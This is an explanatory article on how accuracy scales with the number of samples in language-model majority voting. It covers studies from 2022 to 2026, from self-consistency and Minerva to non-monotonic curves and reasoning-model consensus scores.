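# How accuracy changes with the number of samples in majority voting by language models

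## The first accuracy curves, 2022: self-consistency and Minerva

Majority voting is a way to get a more reliable answer from a language model by asking the same question several times and keeping the most common final answer. It can help because responses to the same question can follow different reasoning and end in different answers. They vary because the model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and usually draws each token at random from a weighted list of candidates. Despite the name, the winning answer only needs more votes than any other answer, even if that is less than half the total.

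Each extra response takes about as much computation as the first, so it matters how much accuracy each one adds. Below, a sample is one independently generated response, and k is the number of samples per question. Researchers at Google plotted the first well-known curves of accuracy against k in 2022. Later models score much higher, but researchers still use the same procedure, measures and explanation of why the curves flatten.

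### The procedure

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, gave the method its usual name, self-consistency. It builds on chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. The steps are these:

1. Put a few worked examples in front of the question. For arithmetic, Wang and colleagues reused eight handwritten examples from the paper that had proposed chain-of-thought prompting.
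2. Sample k responses at a temperature above zero. Temperature sets how much randomness enters the choice of each token. With no randomness at all the model always takes the most probable token (greedy decoding), and all k responses would be identical.
3. Extract the final answer from each response and ignore the reasoning. For arithmetic, this meant the first number after the words "The answer is".
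4. Count the answers and return the most frequent one. In a tie, Wang and colleagues took the answer that had appeared first.

If the extracted answers are $a_1, \dots, a_k$, the result is

$$a_{\text{vote}} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}[a_j = a].$$

The bracket equals 1 when sample j ends in answer a and 0 otherwise, so the sum is the number of votes for a. The arg max is the answer with the most votes.

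Wang and colleagues give the example of Janet, whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each. Greedy decoding gave $14 a day. Five sampled responses gave $26, $18, $14, $18 and $18, so the majority vote gave the correct answer, $18. The three correct responses did the subtraction in slightly different ways, while the two wrong ones made unrelated mistakes and got different answers. Wang and colleagues hypothesised that correct lines of reasoning typically agree on the final answer more often than incorrect ones do. They also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model assigned to the response, but counting all votes equally worked better.

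### What the vote converges to

Three measures recur in this literature. pass@1 is the accuracy of a single response, which evaluators often estimate by averaging over many samples. pass@k is the share of questions for which at least one of k samples is correct. maj@k is the accuracy of the majority vote over k samples; some authors call it cons@k, for "consensus". All three are equal when k = 1.

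For a given question, the model gives each possible final answer with some probability, and these probabilities form the answer distribution. The most probable answer is the modal answer, and its lead over the runner-up is the margin. As k grows, the vote shares approach the underlying probabilities, so the vote settles on the modal answer, whether or not it is correct. Over a whole benchmark, maj@k therefore approaches the voting limit, which is the share of questions whose modal answer is correct.

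The correct answer can win the vote with a probability below 50% if every wrong answer is less likely. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 30%, and fourteen wrong answers have 5% each. With ties broken at random, accuracy rises from 30% for a single response to about 48% with k = 5 samples and 68% with k = 10, and it approaches 100% as k grows. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, also uses 30% to explain why voting works, and *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) points out that even 20% can be enough if the wrong answers all differ from one another. If only two answers are possible, the correct one needs more than 50%. When the most likely answer is wrong, extra samples lower accuracy, an effect that *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) measured on hard science problems.

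So pass@1 does not determine maj@k. Two models that are each right 30% of the time can have very different voting curves, depending on how their wrong answers are distributed. *Which Answers Agree?* (2026) notes that an evaluation log recording only which responses were correct does not generally determine voting accuracy, which also depends on which responses agreed. An evaluator who has kept the answer counts can use the paper's method to average the vote exactly over every subset of size k in the stored pool, which is better than rerunning the vote on random draws.

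### Self-consistency on four models

Wang and colleagues tested the language models UL2 (20 billion parameters), LaMDA (137 billion), PaLM (540 billion) and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3. They sampled LaMDA at a temperature of 0.5 and GPT-3 at 0.7. For the curves, they voted over 1, 5, 10, 20 and 40 samples and averaged ten runs at each size. The following results compare one greedy response with a vote over 40 samples on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems.

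| Model | Greedy | Vote, k = 40 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| UL2-20B | 4.1% | 7.3% | 3.2 |
| GPT-3 (code-davinci-001) | 14.6% | 23.4% | 8.8 |
| LaMDA-137B | 17.1% | 27.7% | 10.6 |
| PaLM-540B | 56.5% | 74.4% | 17.9 |
| GPT-3 (code-davinci-002) | 60.1% | 78.0% | 17.9 |

The stronger models gained more points here, but this does not always hold. Gains are small or absent when accuracy is already near 100% or near zero. On a coin-flip task, voting added half a point to code-davinci-002's score of 99.0%. On a letter-manipulation task, UL2 scored 0.0% with and without voting, since a vote cannot return an answer that the model does not produce.

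*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* presents most of its curves as plots but gives two as numbers, both for UL2-20B, the weakest model in the study. One is for AQuA, a set of algebra questions with five options each, and the other is for MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic word problems. The ± figures are standard deviations over the runs.

| Samples (k) | AQuA | MultiArith |
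|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.7 ± 2.5% | 9.5 ± 1.2% |
| 5 | 24.9 ± 2.6% | 11.3 ± 1.2% |
| 10 | 25.3 ± 1.8% | 12.3 ± 0.8% |
| 20 | 26.7 ± 1.0% | 13.7 ± 0.9% |
| 40 | 26.9 ± 0.5% | 14.7 ± 0.3% |
| One greedy response | 23.6% | 10.7% |

The AQuA column has the usual shape, rising steeply at first and staying nearly flat after 20 samples. It deserves some caution because random guessing among five options scores 20%, so a single sample from UL2 was no better than a guess, and the whole curve covers seven points just above that level. The run-to-run spread also shrinks, from 2.5 points for a single sample to 0.5 for a vote over 40, so the vote is more repeatable as well as more accurate.

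Based on the LaMDA plots, Wang and colleagues advised practitioners to start with 5 or 10 samples, which would bring most of the gain with little computation because performance saturates quickly in most cases. The UL2 results on AQuA fit this advice, with five samples bringing 5.2 of the 7.2 points gained between k = 1 and k = 40. On MultiArith, however, five samples bring only 1.8 of 5.2 points and ten bring 2.8, and accuracy is still rising at 40, so the advice is only a reasonable default.

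The samples also have to differ from one another. Beam search looks for the most probable whole responses instead of drawing them at random, and voting over its outputs was less accurate. With UL2 on AQuA, voting over 40 beams gave 24.2%, against 26.9% for 40 random samples. Taking only the top beam was much worse, with accuracy falling from 23.6% to 10.2% as the search widened from 1 beam to 40. In the same study, the share of samples that agree with the winning answer correlates strongly with accuracy, and later methods that stop sampling early rely on that kind of signal.

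### Minerva

Three months after the self-consistency paper, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) used a much larger k in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*. Their model, Minerva, was PaLM with further training on mathematical web pages and scientific papers, in three sizes. They sampled at a temperature of 0.6. The main test was MATH, which consists of competition problems from middle and high school. Its answers are free-form expressions, so the script that compares them has to treat 1/√3 and √3/3 as equal. They also tested Minerva on OCWCourses, 272 university-level science problems that the team collected from MIT's course materials.

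| Minerva | MATH, greedy → vote | OCWCourses, greedy → vote | GSM8K, greedy → vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 14.1 → 25.4% (k = 256) | 7.7 → 12.5% (k = 64) | 16.2 → 28.4% (k = 100) |
| 62B | 27.6 → 43.4% (k = 256) | 12.9 → 23.5% (k = 64) | 52.4 → 68.5% (k = 100) |
| 540B | 33.6 → 50.3% (k = 64) | 17.6 → 30.8% (k = 64) | 58.8 → 78.5% (k = 40) |

In Google's announcement of *Minerva*, Dyer and Gur-Ari (2022) compared its top MATH score of 50.3% with a previous published best of 6.9%. Most of that gain came from training, since greedy decoding alone reached 33.6%, but majority voting added the last 16.7 points. The 62B model with voting scored 43.4%, higher than the 540B model's 33.6% without it, though generating 256 responses from a model about a ninth of the size takes far more computation than generating one from the larger model.

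The curves flattened early, with accuracy reaching 97% of its large-k value at k = 64 on MATH and at k = 16 on GSM8K. For a model that ends at 43.4% on MATH, quadrupling the samples from 64 to 256 would add only about 1.3 points. The smaller k used for the 540B model therefore probably lowered its accuracy only slightly.

### Greedy or sampled: two baselines

The measured gain from voting depends on the baseline. Lewkowycz and colleagues report results for the 62B model on MATH, scored here by exact string match, which makes them slightly lower than those above. The model scored 26.5% with one greedy response, 21.8% with one response sampled at a temperature of 0.6, and 42.0% with voting. Voting therefore gained 15.5 points over greedy decoding and 20.2 points over a single sample.

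Both numbers are correct, but they are baselines for different comparisons. A curve in k has to start from the accuracy of a single sample, because that is what maj@1 means at the temperature in use. Someone deciding whether to vote at all should compare voting with greedy decoding, which they would otherwise have used. Sampling makes an individual response 4.7 points less accurate than greedy decoding, so voting has to gain more than that over a single sample before it is an improvement.

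The choice of baseline matters when k is small. For UL2 on AQuA, five samples brought 72% of the gain at k = 40 when measured from the single sample, but 39% (1.3 of 3.3 points) when measured from greedy decoding. Ten samples brought about half of the gain over greedy decoding. Papers do not always state which baseline they use, and a "gain from voting" is hard to interpret without one.

### Answers the model finds and the vote misses

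While majority voting levelled off, pass@k kept rising. With 256 samples, Minerva 62B produced a correct final answer at least once on 84.5% of MATH questions, but majority voting got only 43.4% right. More samples can raise pass@k by turning up rare correct answers, but they help majority voting only until it has identified the model's most common answer.

Part of the 84.5% is luck, though, because a response can reach the right number by bad reasoning, and among 256 attempts this will happen now and then. Lewkowycz and colleagues read 25 correct samples by hand, each the only correct one for a question where the vote had failed. Four used a plainly wrong method, four contained a smaller slip, and two depended on a graph. The team estimated that the reasoning was faulty in roughly 30% of such samples and in 8% of correct answers in general. Discounting the 41% of questions that only pass@k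 solved and the 43% that the vote solved by these rates gives 0.70 × 41 + 0.92 × 43, or about 68%. (If all ten doubtful samples count as faulty, the estimate drops to about 64%.) The researchers regarded 68% as a lower bound, because they had picked the cases where lucky answers were most likely.

Even with the corrected figure, there is a gap of about 25 points between the share of questions the model could solve and the share the vote got right. The paper also reports that the 62B model's score on MATH rises from 43.4% to 64.9% when a question counts as correct if any of the five most common answers is right, instead of only the most common one. So on about a fifth of the questions, the correct answer was among the second to fifth most common.

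### Why the curve flattens

Lewkowycz and colleagues argued that voting works because there are many ways to be wrong and few to be right. They called the truth "a Schelling point", a game theory term for a choice that people converge on without communicating. They explained the flattening with a calculation that treats every sample as an independent draw from a fixed answer distribution, whose two most likely answers have probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$.

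After k samples, the vote share of an answer with probability p typically misses p by about $\sqrt{p(1-p)/k}$, its standard deviation. Allow each of the two leading answers an error of two standard deviations, which corresponds to roughly 95% confidence. The vote cannot reliably separate them as long as the two ranges overlap, that is, as long as

$$p_1 - 2\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{k}} < p_2 + 2\sqrt{\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{k}}.$$

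Solving for k gives the number of samples at which the overlap ends:

$$k \approx \frac{4\left(\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)} + \sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

The paper's formula omits the square on the sum in the numerator. This is evidently a slip, because squaring the inequality gives a squared sum. The simplified version the paper then gives, $4/(p_1-p_2)^2$ for two answers near 50%, is correct.

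The number of samples needed depends heavily on the margin between the most common answer and its nearest rival. If the model gives the most common answer 30% of the time and the nearest rival 5%, as in the example of the fourteen scattered errors, majority voting needs about 30 samples. If the rival's share is 20%, it needs about 295, roughly ten times as many, even though the model is equally likely to give the leading answer in both cases.

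Lewkowycz and colleagues called the result a very rough estimate, but later theory supports it. *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) proves that the less probable of two answers ties or beats the other with probability below $e^{-k(\sqrt{p_1}-\sqrt{p_2})^2}$. This bound is about 4% and 5% for the two cases above, at 30 and 295 samples, so the rule is if anything conservative for any single pair of answers. *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) proves that the rule depends on the margin in the right way when the correct answer is the most probable one. On the order of $1/(p_1-p_2)^2$ samples are enough, and in the worst case a vote over fewer fails with a probability that does not shrink.

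A benchmark's curve is the average of its single-question curves. Questions with wide margins settle within the first dozen or so samples and produce the steep early part. Accuracy then rises slowly, because halving the margin quadruples the number of samples needed. By the simplified rule, 64 samples separate answers 25 percentage points apart, and 256 samples separate answers 12.5 points apart. Going from 64 to 256 samples therefore settles only the questions with margins between 12.5 and 25 points, and some of those settle on the wrong answer. GSM8K probably flattened sooner than MATH because its easier problems have wider margins, although the paper does not report the margins.

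## Why accuracy can rise and then fall, 2024 to 2026

The curves of 2022 rose and then levelled off, so extra samples seemed wasteful at worst. Then Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, found benchmarks on which accuracy peaks and then falls as k grows. They attribute this to benchmarks containing both questions on which voting helps and questions on which it hurts. Accuracy on the first kind can stop rising while accuracy on the second is still falling.

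### The experiments on GPT-3.5

The model was GPT-3.5-turbo-0125, an OpenAI chat model from early 2024. Chen and colleagues tested it on four benchmarks and put every question as multiple choice:

- MMLU Physics, 151 high-school physics questions
- TruthfulQA, 817 questions that test whether a model answers truthfully
- GPQA, 198 questions by experts in biology, physics and chemistry
- AVeriTeC, 500 factual claims, which the model had to label as refuted, supported, subject to conflicting evidence or lacking enough evidence

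The study compared ordinary majority voting, called Vote, with a method called Filter-Vote. In Filter-Vote, the model first checks each of its k responses for problems, then judges it "correct" or "wrong". Only the responses judged "correct" are counted in the vote, unless there are none, in which case all k are counted.

On AVeriTeC, the accuracy of both Vote and Filter-Vote rose and then fell between k = 2 and k = 1,000. On MMLU Physics, Vote rose and then fell, while Filter-Vote fell and then rose. The filter did not reliably help, and on TruthfulQA plain Vote's best accuracy was higher than Filter-Vote's. The preprint also covers three other MMLU subjects, using a temperature of 0.7 instead of 0.1, which makes the sampling more random. Accuracy rose and then fell on college mathematics and business ethics, but rose throughout on college chemistry.

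The size of the falls is harder to determine because Chen and colleagues give these curves only as plots, with no peak values or error bars. Each point averages 1,000 runs, but every run redraws its k answers, with replacement, from the same 400 stored responses per question. The averaging removes the noise from redrawing but not the noise from having few questions. On MMLU Physics, each question accounts for two-thirds of a percentage point, so a few questions with nearly tied votes could shape the curve.

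### Easy and hard questions

Chen and colleagues call a question easy if the vote settles on the correct answer as k grows without bound, and hard if it settles on a wrong one. A question is therefore easy for Vote if the model's most common answer is correct, and easy for Filter-Vote if the correct answer is the most common among the responses that pass the filter.

A question is hard only if some wrong answer is more common than the correct one, so a low success rate alone does not make it hard. One hard example is the claim that all US ballots arriving after election day will be thrown out. GPT-3.5 gave the right label 34% of the time and "not enough evidence" 56% of the time, so a vote over many samples almost always returns the wrong label.

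On MMLU Physics, 53% of the questions were easy for Vote and 56% were easy for Filter-Vote. These percentages are also the accuracies the two methods approach as the number of samples grows. Chen and colleagues plotted the easy and hard questions separately and found that accuracy rose with more samples on the easy questions and fell on the hard ones.

Overall accuracy can rise and then fall only if the gains on easy questions come before the losses on hard ones, as the paper's two example claims illustrate. On the easy claim, about Iowa's renewable energy, GPT-3.5 gave the right label 67% of the time and the leading wrong label 29%. By the sample-size rule from the Minerva paper, the vote settles on the right label for that claim after about 24 samples, but takes about 78 to settle on the wrong label for the ballot claim. Between those two points, accuracy on the Iowa claim has little room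 to improve, while accuracy on the ballot claim is still falling.

### The two-answer case

When there are only two possible answers, a short calculation gives the accuracy for any number of samples k. Let q be the probability that one sample is correct, and take k to be odd. (If a coin flip settles ties, an even k gives exactly the same accuracy as k − 1.) The majority is correct when at least $m = (k+1)/2$ samples are correct.

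Now add two more samples. They can change the outcome only if the vote was as close as possible:

- The vote was losing with m − 1 correct samples, and both new samples are correct. This has probability $\binom{k}{m} q^{m+1}(1-q)^{m}$.
- The vote was winning with m correct samples, and both new samples are wrong. This has probability $\binom{k}{m} q^{m}(1-q)^{m+1}$.

Subtracting the second from the first gives the change in accuracy from k to k + 2:

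$$\binom{k}{m}\,[q(1-q)]^{m}\,(2q-1).$$

Accuracy on a question rises with more samples when q is above one half, where the factor 2q − 1 is positive, and falls when q is below one half, where it is negative. The factor $[q(1-q)]^m$ determines how long these changes last. Since q(1 − q) is largest at one half, accuracy on questions with q near one half keeps changing long after it has settled on the others.

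Take a benchmark on which 60% of the questions are easy, with q = 0.85, and 40% are hard, with q = 0.4.

| Samples (k) | Easy questions | Hard questions | Whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0% | 40.0% | 67.0% |
| 3 | 93.9% | 35.2% | 70.4% |
| 5 | 97.3% | 31.7% | 71.1% |
| 7 | 98.8% | 29.0% | 70.9% |
| 9 | 99.4% | 26.7% | 70.3% |
| No limit | 100% | 0% | 60% |

Single-sample accuracy is 0.35 away from one half on the easy questions but only 0.1 away on the hard ones, so the gains run out before the losses do. By k = 5, accuracy on the easy questions can rise by less than 3 more points, but accuracy on the hard ones can still fall by almost 32. At k = 21, benchmark accuracy is back at 67.0%, the same as with a single sample, and it keeps falling towards 60% as k increases.

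Other mixtures give other shapes. Let a be the share of easy questions, let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the success probabilities on easy and hard questions, and define, as Chen and colleagues do,

$$t = 1 + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)\left(\tfrac12-p_2\right)}{p_1(1-p_1)\left(p_1-\tfrac12\right)}.$$

Accuracy rises and then falls when $p_1+p_2 > 1$ and $a > 1-1/t$, and it rises throughout when $p_1+p_2 < 1$ and $a \ge 1-1/t$. Chen and colleagues pair these conditions with the wrong curve shapes in both the preprint and the NeurIPS version. Under their Theorem 2, accuracy on the mixture in the table would therefore rise throughout, which contradicts their simulations.

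The condition on $p_1+p_2$ determines which group is farther from one half and so settles first. The condition on a determines whether going from one sample to three raises accuracy. In the example, $1-1/t$ is 0.35, well below the easy share of 0.6.

Accuracy can also fall before it rises. If 40% of the questions have q = 0.65 and 60% have q = 0.1, accuracy falls from 32.0% at k = 1 to 30.4% at k = 3. It then rises to 32.2% at k = 7 and approaches 40% as k grows. An evaluator who compared only k = 1 and k = 3 would wrongly conclude that voting does not improve accuracy on this benchmark.

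### Finding the best number of samples

The peak lies where the gain on easy questions equals the loss on hard ones. Solving for that point gives the formula of Chen and colleagues for the best k:

$$k^* = 2\,\frac{\log\left(\dfrac{a}{1-a}\cdot\dfrac{2p_1-1}{1-2p_2}\right)}{\log\dfrac{p_2(1-p_2)}{p_1(1-p_1)}}.$$

The formula gives 5.24 for the mixture in the table, and the nearest odd number, 5, is the true peak. Chen and colleagues checked the formula on 15 simulated mixtures, estimating a, $p_1$ and $p_2$ from 100 questions each, and report that it found the best k every time, with values from 1 to 30. Lowering $p_1$ from 0.85 to 0.65 in the example moves the best k from 5 to about 30, so the best k for one benchmark is a poor guide to the best k for another.

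Real benchmarks have more than two kinds of question, and often more than two answers. For these, Chen and colleagues fit a curve to each question. The accuracy on a hard question is modelled as

$$e^{-c_1 k - c_2\sqrt{k} + c_3},$$

and on an easy question as 1 minus an expression of the same form. The constants differ from question to question, and averaging over the questions gives the predicted curve. On AVeriTeC, they fitted the model at k = 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, then compared its predictions with measured accuracy at 100 randomly drawn values of k, and found a close match.

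In a harder test on simulated data, Chen and colleagues fitted the model at k = 1 to 5 and extrapolated to k = 100. For the mixture in the table, the mean squared error was 0.000376, which corresponds to a typical error of 1.9 percentage points. That is nearly half of the 4.1-point rise from k = 1 to the peak, though they call the result accurate. Fitting also requires questions with known answers, because the model has to treat easy and hard questions differently.

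Any single k is a compromise, because accuracy is highest with unlimited samples on easy questions and with one sample on hard ones. In the example, choosing k this way for each question would give 76% accuracy, against 71.1% for the best single k. Chen and colleagues tried asking a model to predict which questions were hard. On the three MMLU subjects from the preprint, GPT-4 was right 66% to 72% of the time, which is 3 to 11 points better than always guessing the more common class. GPT-3.5 did about as well as that guess on one subject and worse on the other two. Later methods set k for each question based on the votes as they arrive, though agreement among the votes does not show whether the leading answer is correct.

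### Every possible two-answer curve

Two kinds of question are enough to make accuracy fall, but the questions in a real benchmark have many different success probabilities. In *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, Liu (2026) works out which accuracy curves any distribution of these probabilities can produce when there are two possible answers.

Liu starts from a cancellation. A question with success probability q and another with 1 − q average exactly 50% at every k, because whatever one gains the other loses. Only the imbalance between the two sides matters. For each distance d from one half, let w(d) be the share of questions at ½ + d minus the share at ½ − d. If $P_k(q)$ is the probability that a vote over k samples is correct, the accuracy on the whole benchmark is

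$$\tfrac12 + \sum_{d} w(d)\left[P_k\left(\tfrac12+d\right) - \tfrac12\right].$$

Liu uses an equivalent quantity, the "signed voting signature", which also handles continuous spreads. Liu proves that the signature and the full curve determine each other, so two benchmarks have the same curve exactly when they have the same imbalance at every distance, even if one contains many more hard questions.

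As the number of samples k grows, the change in accuracy from adding more depends increasingly on questions the model gets right about half the time. Accuracy rises and then falls if easy questions, which the model gets right more than half the time, outnumber hard ones far from one half but are outnumbered close to it. Accuracy never falls if easy questions are at least as common as hard ones at every distance from one half, so a benchmark can contain many hard questions and still have a rising curve. Liu constructs a curve that changes direction infinitely many times, although the rises and falls of any curve add up to at most 50 percentage points.

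Liu gives five benchmarks on which a single sample is correct exactly 75% of the time:

| Shape of curve | Share of questions at each q | Accuracy at k = 5 | Voting limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1/4 at 0, 3/4 at 1 | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Fast drop | 1/3 at 0.25, 2/3 at 1 | 70.1% | 66.7% |
| Dip, then rise | 5/24 at 0.2, 5/24 at 0.6, 7/12 at 1 | 73.8% | 79.2% |
| Rise, then fall | 3/10 at 0.4, 7/10 at 0.9 | 78.9% | 70.0% |
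| Slow rise | 25/49 at 0.51, 24/49 at 1 | 75.4% | 100% |

The benchmark that later falls to 70% has the highest accuracy at k = 5. The benchmark that eventually reaches 100% has barely changed by then, and its accuracy is still only about 79% at k = 101.

### The limits of extrapolation

If an evaluator has J samples for each question, counting the correct ones is enough to estimate the accuracy of majority voting with k samples, for every k up to J. Liu proves that these counts are not enough in general for larger k, because for any J, two benchmarks can have identical distributions of counts but different accuracy curves beyond J. Testing more questions makes the estimates up to J more precise, but extending them beyond J requires more samples per question.

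The voting limit is even harder to determine, and no fixed set of k values is enough to determine it for every benchmark. Suppose every question has q = 0.51 on one benchmark and q = 0.49 on another. At k = 5, their accuracies are 51.9% and 48.1%, a difference that could easily go undetected in a small test, but their limits are 100% and 0%.

Extrapolation is safer when we know something about the questions whose success probability is near one half. Liu shows that if no question's success probability is within δ of one half, accuracy after k samples is within $e^{-2k\delta^2}$ of its limit. With δ = 0.1, 200 samples bring it within 2 percentage points. If the success probabilities are spread smoothly across one half, the guarantee is much weaker, because the possible error shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$. The scaling model of Chen and colleagues avoids this limit by assuming a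 particular shape for each question's curve, so the reliability of its long-range forecasts depends on that assumption.

### More than two answers

The basic explanation also holds for questions with more than two possible answers, since the vote still converges on the most likely answer, right or wrong. But the formulas no longer apply, because success probability alone doesn't determine how accuracy changes with the number of samples. Liu compares two questions that each have three possible answers and the same success probability. On the first, all the errors fall on a single wrong answer, and on the second, they split evenly between two. If the success probability is 40%, three samples give 35.2% accuracy on the first question and 42.4% on the second. As the number of samples grows, accuracy approaches 0% on the first and 100% on the second.

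The hard questions in the 60/40 mixture also had a success probability of 40%. If their errors had been split evenly between two wrong answers, they would have been easy, and accuracy on the benchmark would have approached 100% instead of 60%.

With more than two possible answers, accuracy on even a single question can rise and then fall as samples are added. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 30%, one wrong answer has 35%, and the rest is spread over answers that never repeat. With ties broken at random, accuracy rises from 30% with one sample to about 40% at k = 5, because a few samples are often enough for the two most likely answers to outvote the scattered ones, but too few to reliably separate those two. Accuracy then falls to about 27% at k = 100 and 2% at k = 1,000. Voting can therefore help at first on a hard question, which cannot happen with two answers.

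### Why the 2022 curves did not fall

Neither of the 2022 papers reports the answer distributions that would show why its curves kept rising, so the reasons have to be inferred. The most likely one is that wrong answers to open-ended mathematics problems scatter widely, which makes more questions easy and leaves little accuracy to lose on the hard ones. Minerva 62B was correct on only 21.8% of single samples on MATH, and most of those correct samples presumably came from questions that the vote got right. On a multiple-choice question, by contrast, a model can choose the right option often and still choose a wrong one more often, as GPT-3.5 did with the ballot claim.

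Small k is a weaker explanation for why these studies reported no fall. Wang and colleagues stopped at 40 samples and could have missed a later fall, but Lewkowycz and colleagues went up to 256 on MATH and still reported a plateau. Averaging over questions probably hid some losses, because questions with narrow margins were still improving while others got worse. Multiple choice doesn't always produce a fall either, since UL2's accuracy on the five-option AQuA questions was still rising slightly at k = 40.

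Fewer tests cover models newer than GPT-3.5. One of them, *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, uses hard science problems. Liu also points to a 2024 experiment by Khan and colleagues in which GPT-4-Turbo, acting as a judge, chose between two answers after hearing from a single adviser. Accuracy fell slightly as the number of judge votes grew. Because the task has only two answers, the step formula applies if the votes are independent draws. In that case, the decline means that losses on questions the judge usually got wrong outweighed gains on the rest.

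## Consensus scores of reasoning models, 2024 to 2026

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, the first widely known reasoning model. A reasoning model is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI and others reported scores for a single response and for a majority vote over 64 responses, which they called cons@64. A single response can run to thousands of tokens, so each extra vote takes far more computation than it did in 2022. The same tokens could instead be used for one longer chain.

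*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained a model called R1-Zero. The model wrote 16 responses to each question, and a program rewarded each response for a correct final answer and for using the required format. Training then made responses that scored above their group's average more likely, and the others less likely. DeepSeek gave R1-Zero no worked examples of reasoning, but its responses grew longer, and it began to check its steps and try other approaches. DeepSeek's main model, R1, went through further stages that made its reasoning easier to read.

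### Scores on AIME 2024

The usual test was the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students. Each exam has 15 questions, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, which makes votes easy to count. There are two exams a year, so the AIME 2024 benchmark has 30 questions.

In OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 scored 74% with one sample, 83% with a majority vote over 64 samples, and 93% when a learned scoring function re-ranked 1,000 samples. The table also includes other models from OpenAI's post and the *DeepSeek-R1* report. DeepSeek made the "R1-Distill" models by training existing open models on 800,000 samples generated with R1.

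| Model | pass@1 | cons@64 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (not a reasoning model) | 9.3% | 13.4% | 4.1 |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 56.7% | 12.1 |
| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% | 8.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 28.9% | 52.7% | 23.8 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 50.4% | 80.0% | 29.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 55.5% | 83.3% | 27.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 69.7% | 80.0% | 10.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72.6% | 83.3% | 10.7 |
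| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 70.0% | 86.7% | 16.7 |

Voting helped the small distilled models most. The 7B model was 19 points behind o1 on single responses but matched it after voting. On the 25 questions it answered correctly by majority vote, at most two-thirds of its single responses were correct on average, which left a lot of inconsistency for voting to remove.

Majority voting raised R1 from 79.8% to 86.7%. R1-Zero also reached 86.7%, but the size of its gain differs between versions of the report. The first version gives a single-response score of 71.0% and a vote over 64 samples, for a gain of 15.7 points. The revised version gives a single-response score of 77.9%, and its chart shows a vote over 16 samples, for a gain of 8.8 points.

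### How much noise 30 questions bring

On AIME 2024, one question is worth 3.3 points, which is the whole difference between the voted scores of the 7B and 14B models. If the questions are treated as a random draw from a large pool of similar ones, a score of p has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{30}}.$$

At o1's consensus score of 83.3%, the standard error is 6.8 points, which gives a 95% range of about 70% to 97%. Reducing the standard error to 2 points would take about 350 questions.

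Averaging pass@1 over 64 samples per question reduces the standard error from sampling to at most 1.1 points, but the uncertainty from the choice of questions remains. Comparing voting with single responses on the same questions is more reliable, because the mix of easy and hard questions is the same for both. Even so, o1's gain of 8.9 points amounts to fewer than three questions.

OpenAI also tested voting on the 198 multiple-choice science questions of GPQA Diamond. Voting added 5.5 points for GPT-4o and 5.0 for o1-preview, but only 0.7 for o1, which rose from 77.3% to 78.0%. That put o1 just behind o1-preview's 78.3%, although it was 4 points ahead on single responses. Voting probably helped o1 so little because, on the questions it still missed, most of its votes went to the same wrong option. Its biology score fell from 69.2% to 68.4% with voting, but there are only 19 biology questions,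 too few for this drop to be meaningful by itself.

### The dispute over Grok 3

In February 2025, xAI published a chart of AIME 2025 scores for its new Grok 3 models. According to Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy*, Grok 3 scored 93.3% and Grok 3 mini 90.8% with cons@64. With a single response each, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 86.6% at its high setting, Grok 3 mini scored 82%, and Grok 3 scored 77.3%.

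Tech Edition's *Did xAI mislead the public about Grok 3's benchmarks?* reports that an OpenAI employee accused xAI of publishing misleading results. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that the company had followed OpenAI's practice. OpenAI had included consensus scores in its o1 charts, but those charts compared only OpenAI models and gave both single-sample and consensus scores for each.

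The choice of measure decided the ranking. Grok 3 led o3-mini by 6.7 points, or two questions. Voting had added 6.9 points for R1 and 8.9 for o1 on the previous year's test, and a similar gain would have brought o3-mini level with Grok 3. The mismatch did not matter on AIME 2024, where *Grok 3 Scales Up* notes that Grok 3 mini beat o3-mini even in its usual mode. Even with the same k, two models could use different amounts of computation, because one may write much longer responses. In a TechCrunch article reposted by Kowatek, the researcher Nathan Lambert said that nobody outside the companies knew how much computation each model's best score had taken.

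### Correct answers that voting leaves unused

Experiments with Minerva had already shown that pass@k keeps rising after majority voting levels off. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) used far more samples in *Large Language Monkeys*, drawing 10,000 per question from two Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, on 128 questions each from GSM8K and MATH. For over 95% of the questions, at least one sample was correct. The paper describes majority voting as levelling off after about 100 samples in one place and after several hundred in another.

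Two other selection methods used a reward model, which is a model trained to score responses. One kept the response with the highest score, and the other weighted each vote by its score. The accuracy of both also levelled off. For the 8B model on MATH, increasing the number of samples from 100 to 10,000 raised pass@k from 82.9% to 98.4%, but raised the accuracy of the best of the three selection methods only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

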